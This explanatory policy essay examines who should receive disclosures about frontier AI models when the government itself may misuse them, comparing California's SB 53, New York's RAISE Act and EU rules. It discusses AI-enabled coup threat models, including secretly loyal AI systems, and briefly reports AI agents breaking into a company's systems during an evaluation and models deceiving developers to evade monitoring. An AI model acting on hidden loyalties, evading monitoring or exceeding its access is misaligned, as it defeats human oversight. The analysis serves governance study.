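# Who should receive disclosures about AI when the government may misuse it: regulators, the public, or several independent bodies

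## The question: what is disclosed, to whom, and who might abuse it

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have information that outsiders cannot easily get, such as what their newest models can do and who is using them. Each law sets its own threshold for which companies count as frontier developers. Government agencies hold similar information about the AI they buy or build. A disclosure gives some of this information to another person or body. Under regulator-only disclosure, a government agency receives it in confidence and has no duty to publish it. Public disclosure lets anyone read it without the government's permission. Hybrid designs lie between the two. For example, a developer might report to a legislative committee, a court, or several bodies at once.

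Most regulators belong to the executive branch, the part of government that runs agencies, the military and law enforcement, and that the President leads in the United States. This arrangement works well enough when a company is suspected of misusing AI, but it may not work when the government is.

In a hypothetical case, a developer gives a government office early access to an unreleased model. A few weeks later, an engineer reviewing the usage logs finds that the office has been giving the model the names of opposition politicians, their donors and some journalists, and asking which would be easiest to prosecute. The law requires the developer to report misuse to one agency, in confidence. The head of that agency and the head of the office owe their jobs to the same head of government. This makes the agency a captured recipient, meaning one that the suspected abuser controls or can silence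 or dismiss.

Parts of the invented case have happened in reality, though not all in one place. In September 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, published a report on misuse of its products. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that a consultant to Mali's national security authorities had used Claude to build a system that collects data from mobile operators and compiles dossiers on people. It also reports that Chinese officials had used Claude to judge how politically sensitive social media posts were and to pick targets for "control", which could include coercive questioning. The people watched in the various operations included pro-democracy figures in Hong Kong and opponents of the Iranian regime abroad, according to Vanguard's *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026). Anthropic banned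 the accounts and, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate". Telling the authorities at home is sensible when the abuser is a foreign government, but in the invented case those authorities are the problem.

Those operations all used released models, but governments also get access to unreleased ones. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April, citing two unnamed sources, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to around 40 organisations, only 12 of them named. It was unclear how the NSA was using it. Other organisations with access mostly scanned their own systems for security holes, and nothing in the story suggests political use. Reuters repeated the claim in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*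 (2026), but said it could not immediately verify it. Axios also reported that the Pentagon had demanded earlier in the year to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass domestic surveillance and the development of autonomous weapons.

### Internal deployment and government use

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". This often happens before a public release or without one. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. Internal systems may have fewer restraints than the ones customers see. Developers train public models to refuse harmful requests, but their researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with every request. How far the practice extends is partly guesswork,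 as Stix and colleagues admit, because companies publish so little about it. After a public release, outsiders can spot problems, and companies often fix them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that systems kept internal get no such scrutiny.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, instead count as internally deployed any model that a lab uses for privileged tasks, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use the same model. Neither definition covers the office in the invented case, because an outside customer with early access is not the developer and does not work inside the lab. A duty to report on internal deployment could therefore miss the use that the engineer was worried about.

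Government AI use means the use of any AI system by an agency, an army or a police force, whether it built the system or got it from a company. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that only 18% of countries require public disclosure of government AI systems, the worst result for any indicator in the index. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes that intelligence agencies process data with AI almost entirely in secret, and that governments which regulate AI, including Britain's, exempt these agencies from many of the rules. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warns that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models gives it a surveillance tool that it could use on Americans. Outsiders have little means of checking whether it does.

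### What a disclosure can contain

Charnock and colleagues have published one useful list. Another is in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. Together, the lists cover five kinds of content.

| Content | What it tells a recipient | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the model can do, including models that only the developer uses | Whether the model could compile and rank files on thousands of people |
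| Users and uses | Who has access, for what, and with how much computing power | That the office is sorting its opponents by how easily it could prosecute them |
| Trained rules | How the developer trained the model to behave, and whose orders win in a conflict | Whether the model ought to have refused |
| Safeguards | How the developer monitors use and tests its defences | Whether the developer had exempted government customers from monitoring |
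| Incidents | What went wrong and how the developer responded | What the engineer found |

Developers usually write the trained rules down in a document called a model spec.

The lists differ most on users and uses. Charnock and colleagues would ask which kinds of task a model does in the lab, how long it runs without human steering, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and roughly how many employees have access and how senior they are. These questions are all about the lab, so a developer could answer them truthfully without mentioning the office. Forethought asks who is using AI systems and for what, and singles out military use as a case where the answer matters most. For political misuse, that item matters more than the other four combined, because no one can learn from a model's benchmark scores whose names the office typed in.

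### Five choices inside "transparency"

People who call for transparency often focus on what a report should contain. A disclosure rule must also settle at least who receives the report, when they receive it, how anyone checks it, and whom the recipient may tell.

A disclosure rule's failures can be hardest to notice when they involve what is disclosed. The developer could describe the office's work as "document analysis", which would be true but too vague to be useful. Redaction, the removal of sensitive passages before a document goes to more people, can have the same effect if it removes the office's name.

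Stix and colleagues recommend sharing critical information with cleared staff inside the company and with relevant government agencies. Charnock and colleagues suggest a high-level public report, with the sensitive detail going to regulators or to trusted third parties such as METR, which evaluates AI models. Both papers focus mainly on what could go wrong inside AI companies, where systems might escape control, insiders might misuse them, and power might build up unseen. A government agency is a natural place to report those dangers. Neither proposal was mainly meant for the invented case, but a law that adopted only the government part of either would send the engineer's finding to the captured agency.

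Even a good disclosure rule can fail if reports arrive too late. Charnock and colleagues propose a report whenever a developer's internal use changes significantly, or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. If the office starts its work six weeks before an election and the developer decides that one more customer is not a significant change, the report may arrive after the vote.

Whoever receives a report has to trust the sender unless somebody can inspect the models or the logs. Charnock and colleagues concede this, and point to a recent exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. They also argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because California's frontier AI law, SB 53, makes large developers publish a safety framework, which leaves a written record. That argument seems weaker for confidential reports.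 If only one agency holds the record, only that agency can catch a lie, and a captured agency may prefer to let it stand. A cryptographic commitment helps with part of the problem. It is a short published code that lets anyone who later sees a secret document detect whether it has been changed, though it cannot show that the document was true to begin with.

Onward disclosure is a recipient's legal right to pass on what it has learned, including to the public. It gets less attention than the rest but may matter more, because a recipient without it may be unable to object publicly, however much it knows. Some designs make the right collective. Under threshold release, for example, sealed information opens only when a set number of recipients agree.

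Two laws can require identical disclosures but differ in who learns of an abuse and who can raise it publicly. Suppose both require the same report, including a line stating that the office submits several thousand named people a month for ranking by legal exposure. One law sends the report to an agency under the President and punishes anyone who reveals it. Only a few employees at the developer, a few officials at the agency, and the office itself then know, and any of them who speaks up risks being fired or prosecuted. The other law sends the report to the same agency and also to a legislative committee, whose members come from every party, probably include some people on the office's list, and may raise the report in open session.

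### Why the executive is a suspect

Governments misused information about their opponents long before AI. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson distinguishes military coups, in which officers seize power abruptly, from executive coups, in which a sitting head of state removes the checks on their power one at a time. Mature democracies have resisted military coups well, but he is less confident about executive coups, and gives Venezuela as the fullest example and Hungary as a more recent case of backsliding. His work with Finnveden and Hadshar identifies three features of advanced AI that would increase the danger.

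One risk is AI that is loyal to institutional leaders. Even dictators depend on other people. A president who wants to harass opponents needs officials who will do it and clerks who will not leak it, and any of them can refuse. An agency that replaced them with AI systems built to follow the leader's orders would remove that check. The leader would not have to hide the change. Davidson tells AXRP that a president could openly argue that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, and he is not confident that the text of the US Constitution rules this out. If he is right, a regulator that enforces the law could read a complete and honest report and find no violation.

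AI can also have secret loyalties, serving one person while appearing to serve the institution that uses it. Forethought most fears that a company's chief executive could replace staff with obedient AI systems and order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, and eventually a military would buy one. Officials or foreign adversaries might also insert secret loyalties, but a head of state may not need to, since he can demand obedience openly.

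The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. Training costs may reduce the number of frontier developers, and a government may merge those that remain into one project on security grounds. Inside each project, a few executives or officials may keep the models' strongest hacking or political strategy abilities for themselves. When Forethought published the report in April 2025, no rule required developers to disclose publicly what their internal models could do.

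All this depends on AI far more capable than what existed when the three wrote, as they acknowledge, and their accounts of presidents with robot armies are illustrations, not evidence that such a plan exists. But abuse on the scale of the invented case needs much less capable AI. According to Axios, a single office in China now does the religious affairs intelligence work of many teams of analysts, using an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the outlet that AI was making surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. It is cheaper because it needs fewer analysts, which also leaves fewer people who might balk at an order or tell somebody about it.

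The three risk factors are also not equally easy to detect through disclosure. If developers have trained a system to put a leader's orders above the law, an honest model spec will show it. A list of who has access can expose exclusive access. Secret loyalties will not appear in any document their maker writes, so finding one takes an auditor who can examine the model and its training data, and even then it may be very hard.

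### Three threat cases

Who counts as an independent recipient depends on who the abuser is, and there are three possibilities to plan for.

The developer may misuse AI on its own, as in the story of the chief executive and his obedient systems. The executive branch may also do so on its own, as in the invented case, where the developer is a witness. Or the two may collude. For example, a developer might give officials a model without safeguards in return for contracts or protection from regulation, and leave it out of its reports.

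A reasonably good way to sort the recipients is by whether the suspected abuser can dismiss them, give them orders, or cut off what they need to do their work.

| Recipient | Company alone | Executive alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator in the national executive | Independent | Captured | Captured |
| State regulator under a governor | Independent | Independent of the President | Independent, but relies on the company's report |
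| Legislative committee | Independent | Opposition members are; the President's party may not be | Same, with less to go on |
| Court | Independent | Mostly, though the executive carries out its orders | Same, but somebody must bring a case |
| Outside auditor | Partly, if the company controls its access | Independent, unless it needs government clearance or money | Doubtful |
| Press and public | Independent | Independent, though open to pressure | Independent, but dependent on leaks |

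A regulator inside the executive is a good recipient when the potential abuser is a company, but a bad one in the other two cases. Removing it would weaken the defence against companies, which Forethought considers at least as worrying as heads of state when it comes to secret loyalties. Forethought wants officials in the executive to receive sensitive information, but never to be the only recipients.

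Independent recipients also need someone to give them the information. In the invented case, the developer can see the logs and is willing to write down what they show. After Mali's government lost access to Claude, Axios reports, it ended up running its surveillance platform locally on other models, where Anthropic could no longer monitor it. If the executive branch in the developer's home country does the same, the developer has nothing to report, and the disclosure has to come from the agency itself or from someone who works there. If the developer colludes with the government, it still has the logs but will not volunteer them, so disclosure depends on an auditor with a right to inspect them or an employee prepared to take the risk.

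## What present rules send to regulators and what they publish

A frontier developer based in San Francisco owes most of its disclosures to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on large developers, defined as those whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous year. They must publish some documents on their websites and send others to a state office. The engineer's finding in the invented case would probably appear in none of these documents, based on the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

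### What SB 53 makes public

Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. It must cover ten topics, including the capability levels they treat as dangerous, their use of outside evaluators, and the risks of using their own models internally. Lawmakers left the standards to the companies, so a developer could comply with the law by writing a fairly weak framework and following it. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

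Developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. A smaller developer's report needs to include little more than the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and explain how much outside evaluators were involved.

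The developer's duty to publish a transparency report in the invented case depends on whether it "deployed" the model. SB 53 defines deploying as making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. An office that ranks politicians by how easy they would be to prosecute is plainly using the model, so giving it early access looks like deployment. But a developer that wanted to avoid publishing the report could call the access an evaluation.

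Even a complete report might not expose the office, because developers have to state a model's intended uses and its "generally applicable" restrictions but do not have to name customers. If the developer had quietly lifted a restriction for one government client, the report could still describe the general rule accurately.

Developers may also redact what they publish, without an official's advance approval, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

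### What goes to the Office of Emergency Services

The confidential reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The office runs a secure portal for two kinds of report, as described on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

One kind of report covers critical safety incidents. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be a law enforcement agency. Members of the public can report incidents too, but Cal OES has to review only the developers' reports.

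The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers tampering with or theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control over a model, but only if someone is injured or killed. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This may not have met the definition, since nobody is known to have been hurt and the agents were taking part in an evaluation at the time.

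The other kind of report is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use of its models. The developer must send this summary to Cal OES every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses and gives Cal OES in writing. Cal OES must restrict access to these summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

Some press accounts miss the distinction between models a company deploys and those it uses internally. An explainer that CNA carried in September 2026 said that California requires large AI companies to assess risks such as loss of control and to disclose those assessments to the public. That is roughly right for deployed models, though the public gets summaries, possibly with redactions. For internal use, the public can read the company's framework for handling such risks but has no right to read what its assessments found.

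SB 53 also exempts reports from certain employees, incident reports and internal-use summaries from the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone request state documents. Cal OES could therefore refuse a journalist's request for an internal-use summary, even a worrying one.

The two kinds of report differ most in whether officials may pass them on. Cal OES and the state Attorney General may send incident reports and reports from employees to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. This provision does not mention internal-use summaries, either in AGORA's copy or in the codified section at CounselStack. It does not expressly forbid Cal OES from sharing them, but a cautious official who had read the need-to-know rule would probably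 conclude that sharing was not allowed. The Legislature therefore has no clear right to see the summaries, even though it created the requirement for them.

From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must also send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must produce a similar report on what employees have disclosed. Neither report has to cover the internal-use summaries. There are so few large frontier developers that Cal OES may have to keep its report very general to prevent readers from guessing which company it is about.

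One provision lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's incident reporting. The federal rule must be at least roughly as strict, but it need not require any report to California. A developer could then satisfy the state by reporting only to the federal government, where the President can very likely dismiss the officials who receive the report. He has no such power over Cal OES.

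Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. Californians elect the Attorney General separately from the Governor, so enforcement does not depend on the person who runs Cal OES. But someone must first notice the violation, which is harder when the document is confidential.

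### Why the invented case falls outside SB 53

SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Using a model to rank a government's opponents for prosecution meets neither part of this test, so it would not be reportable even if it ruined thousands of lives.

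Legislators also excluded "lawful activity of the federal government" from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. This exclusion might not cover unlawful activity by a federal office, but before reporting, the developer would have to decide for itself whether the office was breaking the law. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a secrecy clause in such a contract might override a reporting duty.

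The engineer could still speak up with some legal protection. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the act to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. But the act protects only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it does not protect reports to the press. California's general whistleblower law still applies to reports of other lawbreaking and may be the engineer's better option.

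### How internal-use assessments became confidential

An earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers publish risk assessments for the models they use internally. By September 11, 2025, when the bill returned to committee, legislators had replaced this with a requirement to give Cal OES a confidential summary. The analysis for that hearing, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists the change among several made "to address opposition concerns".

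Most of the other changes on the list also weakened the bill. Legislators dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which left outside auditors and testers unprotected, and added the exemption for lawful federal activity. For internal use, the same round of amendments removed both public disclosure and the audits, so Cal OES was left with a summary written by the company and no independent check on it.

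The committee thought internal reports were important. According to its analysis, the most serious risks may appear well before a model's release, while transparency reports cover only released models. This is a reason for someone to see the assessments, but it does not settle who should.

The Legislature gave its reason for secrecy in the act's closing section, where it found that publishing incident reports, internal-use assessments or employees' reports could endanger people or hamper the response to an incident. Trade secrets are not part of that finding, although they appear elsewhere in the act and were a large part of the industry's case.

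Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, made that case in a joint letter that the committee reproduced. They still objected after the summaries became confidential. They argued that quarterly reports were unnecessary and that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal them from Cal OES. The groups cited California's expert working group on frontier AI, which had advised caution about revealing specific vulnerabilities. But in the passage they quoted, the working group first acknowledged that developers can publish general details about risks "without undermining security". The passage therefore supports redacting the dangerous parts at least as well as withholding everything.

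SB 53 already takes the redaction approach for released models. There may be good reasons to be stricter about internal ones, since an assessment could reveal a product to competitors months early or describe unfinished defences. In its finding, the Legislature does not explain why publishing a redacted version would not prevent this.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to California's SB 53. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, while SB 53 allows 15 days. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, whose head the Governor appoints. The office also publishes an annual report. Charnock and colleagues include RAISE among the laws that require non-public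 reports on internal AI use.

The agreed amendments lower the maximum fines for violating the transparency rules to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that California's committee compared with SB 53 in 2025 would have set them at $10 million and $30 million.

Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, much like the ones California dropped. An auditor with access to customer records could notice that a government client was using a model without the usual restrictions, but one who only checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework might never open those records. So for political misuse, the audit's scope and the auditor's freedom to tell anyone besides the developer and the state matter about as much as the auditor's independence.

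In the EU, developers report to the AI Office under the July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Signatories send the AI Office their safety frameworks and, normally before putting a model on the European market, a Model Report. This must describe how the developer has used the model and expects it to be used, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Charnock and colleagues, who quote this line, add that neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies which facts about internal deployment a developer should disclose.

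The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and must keep confidential information secret. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the public may get less information than in California.

The EU defines a serious incident more broadly than California does, however, and includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If the office in the invented case belonged to an EU government, its ranking of politicians and journalists might qualify, though one could argue that a system doing what its user asked has not had an "incident". The AI Act also does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a government that wanted to hide such a project would have a reason to describe it that way.

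The AI Office has an advantage as a recipient of disclosures about abuses by the US government, because no US president can fire its staff. An American developer that sells in Europe may therefore already be reporting to a fairly independent recipient, though only on a narrow set of risks. The US government might try to limit what the developer sends. The Trump administration had not released its own framework for frontier models by mid-October 2026, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether that framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

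### What US agencies publish about their own AI

The rules above require companies to report. The main US rules on the government's own use of AI concern inventories of each agency's AI uses. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires agencies to list current and planned uses and to publish the lists as far as practicable, while protecting sensitive law enforcement and national security information. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the President's executive office, oversees the process. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, requires agencies to update their inventories at least once a year, send them to OMB and post a public version.

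The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to list their individual uses of AI. The memorandum also excludes AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that includes computer systems for intelligence work and military command. The NSA is both an intelligence agency and part of the Pentagon, so its reported use of Mythos Preview would not appear in any public inventory.

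A civilian agency has to list its uses of AI, but it writes the entries itself. If the office in the invented case were part of such an agency, a vague entry could hide its work. The agency could also leave the project out as sensitive law enforcement work, and the people judging whether that was reasonable would be in the same executive branch. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, can look beyond the published lists by auditing what agencies do with AI, but this is a small check given the number of systems involved.

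Inventories work reasonably well for ordinary government AI. A reader can learn that an agency uses a model to sort benefit claims or translate documents, and can then ask hard questions about it. Inventories work badly for surveillance, where abuse would do the most damage, because the exemptions are widest there.

### Federal law and the proposals to change it

No federal law gives AI developers a general duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour or alarming new capabilities. Disclosure instead depends on rules written for other purposes, according to CNA's explainer. Public companies must tell investors about a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material. State laws require companies to notify people when certain personal data leaks. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers about safety. A developer that discovered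 political misuse by a customer could easily find that none of these rules applied.

Congress had passed no AI law by mid-October 2026 and was out of session until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. A White House task force is developing a process for companies to report incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Members of Congress have introduced a separate bill on dangerous model behaviour.

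The broadest proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. It would apply to developers that have trained a frontier model and have at least $500 million in annual revenue. The draft borrows heavily from the state laws, according to analysts at the law firm DLA Piper cited in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). The firm's own summary, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (DLA Piper, 2026), lists sections on disclosure, third-party audits and retaliation against whistleblowers.

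Under a proposed federal bill, developers would publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the government. Independent organisations would audit them, but the Department of Commerce would oversee the auditors, as ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) reports. The audits could improve on California's rules, which don't require an independent check of what developers write. But the President can dismiss the Secretary of Commerce. If the White House were suspected of misusing AI, it would have authority over the auditors' overseer and might be able to pressure the auditors themselves.

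The draft would also establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, in law and give it $100 million a year for three years. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* adds that the GAO would have to evaluate how federal agencies are adopting AI. This provision may be more useful against misuse by agencies because the GAO reports to Congress, though a study of how well adoption is going would not have to look for abuse. Hendrix also mentions a provision for a study of "jawboning", the practice of officials informally pressuring AI companies.

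The draft quickly met opposition, partly because it would suspend state laws on model development for three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against it within hours. In July, House members from both parties introduced a smaller bill based on the draft, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In October, Anthropic began circulating its own draft, which would require developers to publish what their tests of powerful models found and submit the models to independent evaluation.

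Other proposals would give the federal government more information about AI's role in building AI. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a regulatory blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It proposes that developers report confidentially to the federal government on how far they have automated their own research and development. The reports would be due every quarter and whenever something material changed. The group worries that AI might speed up AI research so much that officials writing standards would miss important advances.

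In October the group proposed a framework on the same subject. According to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), it would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models and would give the U.S. government a closer view of the process.

These reports would help the government spot a company whose AI systems were rapidly improving their successors with little human review. That addresses one of Forethought's main fears, that a chief executive will use obedient systems to build secretly loyal ones. But confidential reporting to Washington gives only the executive branch a detailed view of the most capable private AI, which would also help a president who wanted exclusive access to those capabilities. The reports also would not cover the invented case, because the office is an outside customer.

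The table covers the rules that exist now or take effect in January 2027, so it leaves out the federal proposals and Illinois's audits.

| Information | State regulator (California, New York) | EU AI Office | US federal government | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Published version | Full version | Published version | Yes, with redactions; in the EU, a summary where necessary |
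| Risk assessments of released models | Published summary | In the Model Report | Published summary | Summary in California; in the EU, only where necessary |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Confidential reports | Some detail in the Model Report | No general duty | No |
| Serious incidents | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | If California passes a report on, or in some emergencies | Anonymised annual summary in California from 2027 |
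| Which customers use a model, and for what | No general duty | Expected uses, not a customer list | No general duty | No |
| Civilian federal agencies' AI uses | Public inventory | Public inventory | OMB receives the inventory | Yes, with exemptions |
| Military and intelligence AI uses | No | No | Internal records | No individual listing required |

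## The case for confidential reporting to a regulator

California, New York and the EU all send developers' most sensitive AI reports to a government office and keep them from the public. The argument for doing this has four premises:

1. Some of the information would help attackers or competitors if it became public.
2. A regulator needs the information anyway.
3. Developers tell a regulator more when they trust it to keep quiet.
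4. The regulator will use what it learns for the public's benefit.

The claim about candour extends the argument for secrecy beyond information that is dangerous to publish. If developers would hold back without confidentiality, the argument can justify keeping harmless information secret too. In the invented case, the claim that the regulator will serve the public is the obvious weak point, but the other claims are open to doubt even when nobody suspects the government of wrongdoing.

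### Sorting secrets by the harm they could do

Anyone who stole a frontier model's weights could run the model on rented computers, retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, and share copies that nobody could take back. Publishing the weights would let everyone do this. A vulnerability, such as a prompt that reliably gets around a model's safeguards, is also dangerous until the developer fixes it. Training methods are probably more useful to competitors than to criminals, since copying them could save months of expensive experiments.

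Many of the facts that people want disclosed are much less sensitive. If a developer announced that its internal model could find security holes better than most human experts, a hacker would learn that such a model exists but would be no closer to having one. A competitor would gain slightly more, because spending money on something is easier to justify when it is known to be possible. The number of employees with access seems of little use to anyone. Some rules of use are already public, since OpenAI and Anthropic publish their model specs.

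| Information | Who gains if it becomes public | How bad that would be |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone with enough computing power | Severe and irreversible |
| Unpatched vulnerabilities | Attackers | Severe until the developer fixes them |
| Training methods | Competing developers, including foreign ones | Costly for the developer, and possibly for national security |
| The existence of a capability | Competitors, a little | Mild, and mostly over once the developer releases the model |
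| Number of internal users | Almost nobody | Negligible in most cases |
| Rules of use | People looking for loopholes | Mild, if the methods for detecting misuse stay secret |

Some information is dangerous to publish, but disclosure laws mostly require other information. No law in California, New York or the EU requires developers to publish their weights. A quarterly summary of internal risks might well mention an unpatched vulnerability, which is a good reason to redact that paragraph.

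Defenders of secrecy can reply that details which are harmless separately can be revealing together. A competitor who knew how many researchers were using an internal model, how much computing power they had and how much faster they were working might be able to estimate when the next model would be ready. This risk seems real, but developers could reduce it by giving rough figures, such as "fewer than a hundred employees" instead of a weekly count.

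A customer's name is harder to place in the table. Developers keep their customer lists secret for ordinary commercial reasons, and a counter-intelligence agency may have a legitimate reason to hide which model it uses. But a report on the invented case would be almost useless without the name.

### Would foreign rivals find out anyway?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, thinks people exaggerate the downsides of openness. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he predicts that the first developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI) will hide it for months. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. When he wrote the paper, he guessed that the public typically heard about a new frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed.

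He expects the Chinese government to find out anyway, through spying and hacking. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, the secret US programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its leaders hid it from Congress, partly because they feared Congress would cut off its funding, yet Stalin ended up knowing more about it than Congress did. If AI secrecy works the same way, it will keep legislators and citizens uninformed without slowing China much.

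Kokotajlo used to think that openness would lead to an intense race, which someone would win by cutting corners on safety or by using AI aggressively to seize power. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces. Stix and colleagues, however, would tell the public very little about internal systems, partly to avoid "undue race dynamics". The disagreement is mainly about whether rivals could move much faster than they already do.

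Even Kokotajlo would not publish everything. He wants to keep model weights away from terrorists, and he concedes that bad actors would learn some things sooner. But he argues that publishing what internal models can do, along with the developer's argument that they are safe, would mostly give the Chinese government information that it already had or that would not help it catch up.

The Manhattan Project is not a perfect precedent for him, because its secrecy worked fairly well against Germany, the rival it was founded to beat. German physicists in British custody in August 1945 could hardly believe the news of Hiroshima. The secrecy failed against the Soviet Union, which had well-placed spies.

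Something similar may be true of AI. China's intelligence services can probably learn what an American developer's best model can do, but a smaller AI company or a criminal group may not be able to. Competing companies can learn from researchers who change jobs or gossip, and anyone can test a model after its release. Keeping a capability secret from competitors therefore gives the developer a few months' head start. That matters a lot to a company in a close race, but it is a weak reason to keep the public uninformed. Kokotajlo's objection seems right for disclosures that a capability exists, but much less convincing for disclosures of training methods or vulnerabilities, which would help people who could never have stolen them.

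### Trade secrets and what agencies may publish

Under US law, as summarised in *Publicizing Corporate Secrets* (Morten 2023), a trade secret is information that has economic value because competitors do not know it, and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. A training method easily meets both conditions. The number of employees with access to a model probably has too little economic value to qualify, and rules of use that a developer has already published are no longer secret.

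Once a federal agency holds the information, however, the law protects much more than trade secrets from disclosure. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, but its Exemption 4 allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and "confidential" commercial information. Public Citizen's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* explains that for decades, courts treated commercial information as confidential only if releasing it would probably cause its owner substantial competitive harm or would make it harder for the government to get such information in the future.

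The Supreme Court ended that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money individual shops took through SNAP, the federal food-stamp programme. An appeals court sided with the newspaper, finding that annual totals revealed too little about a shop's profits, stock or sales trends to help competitors, according to Justia's *Argus Leader Media v. Food Marketing Institute* (2018). The Supreme Court reversed that decision six to three, holding that commercial information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The owner does not have to show substantial competitive harm.

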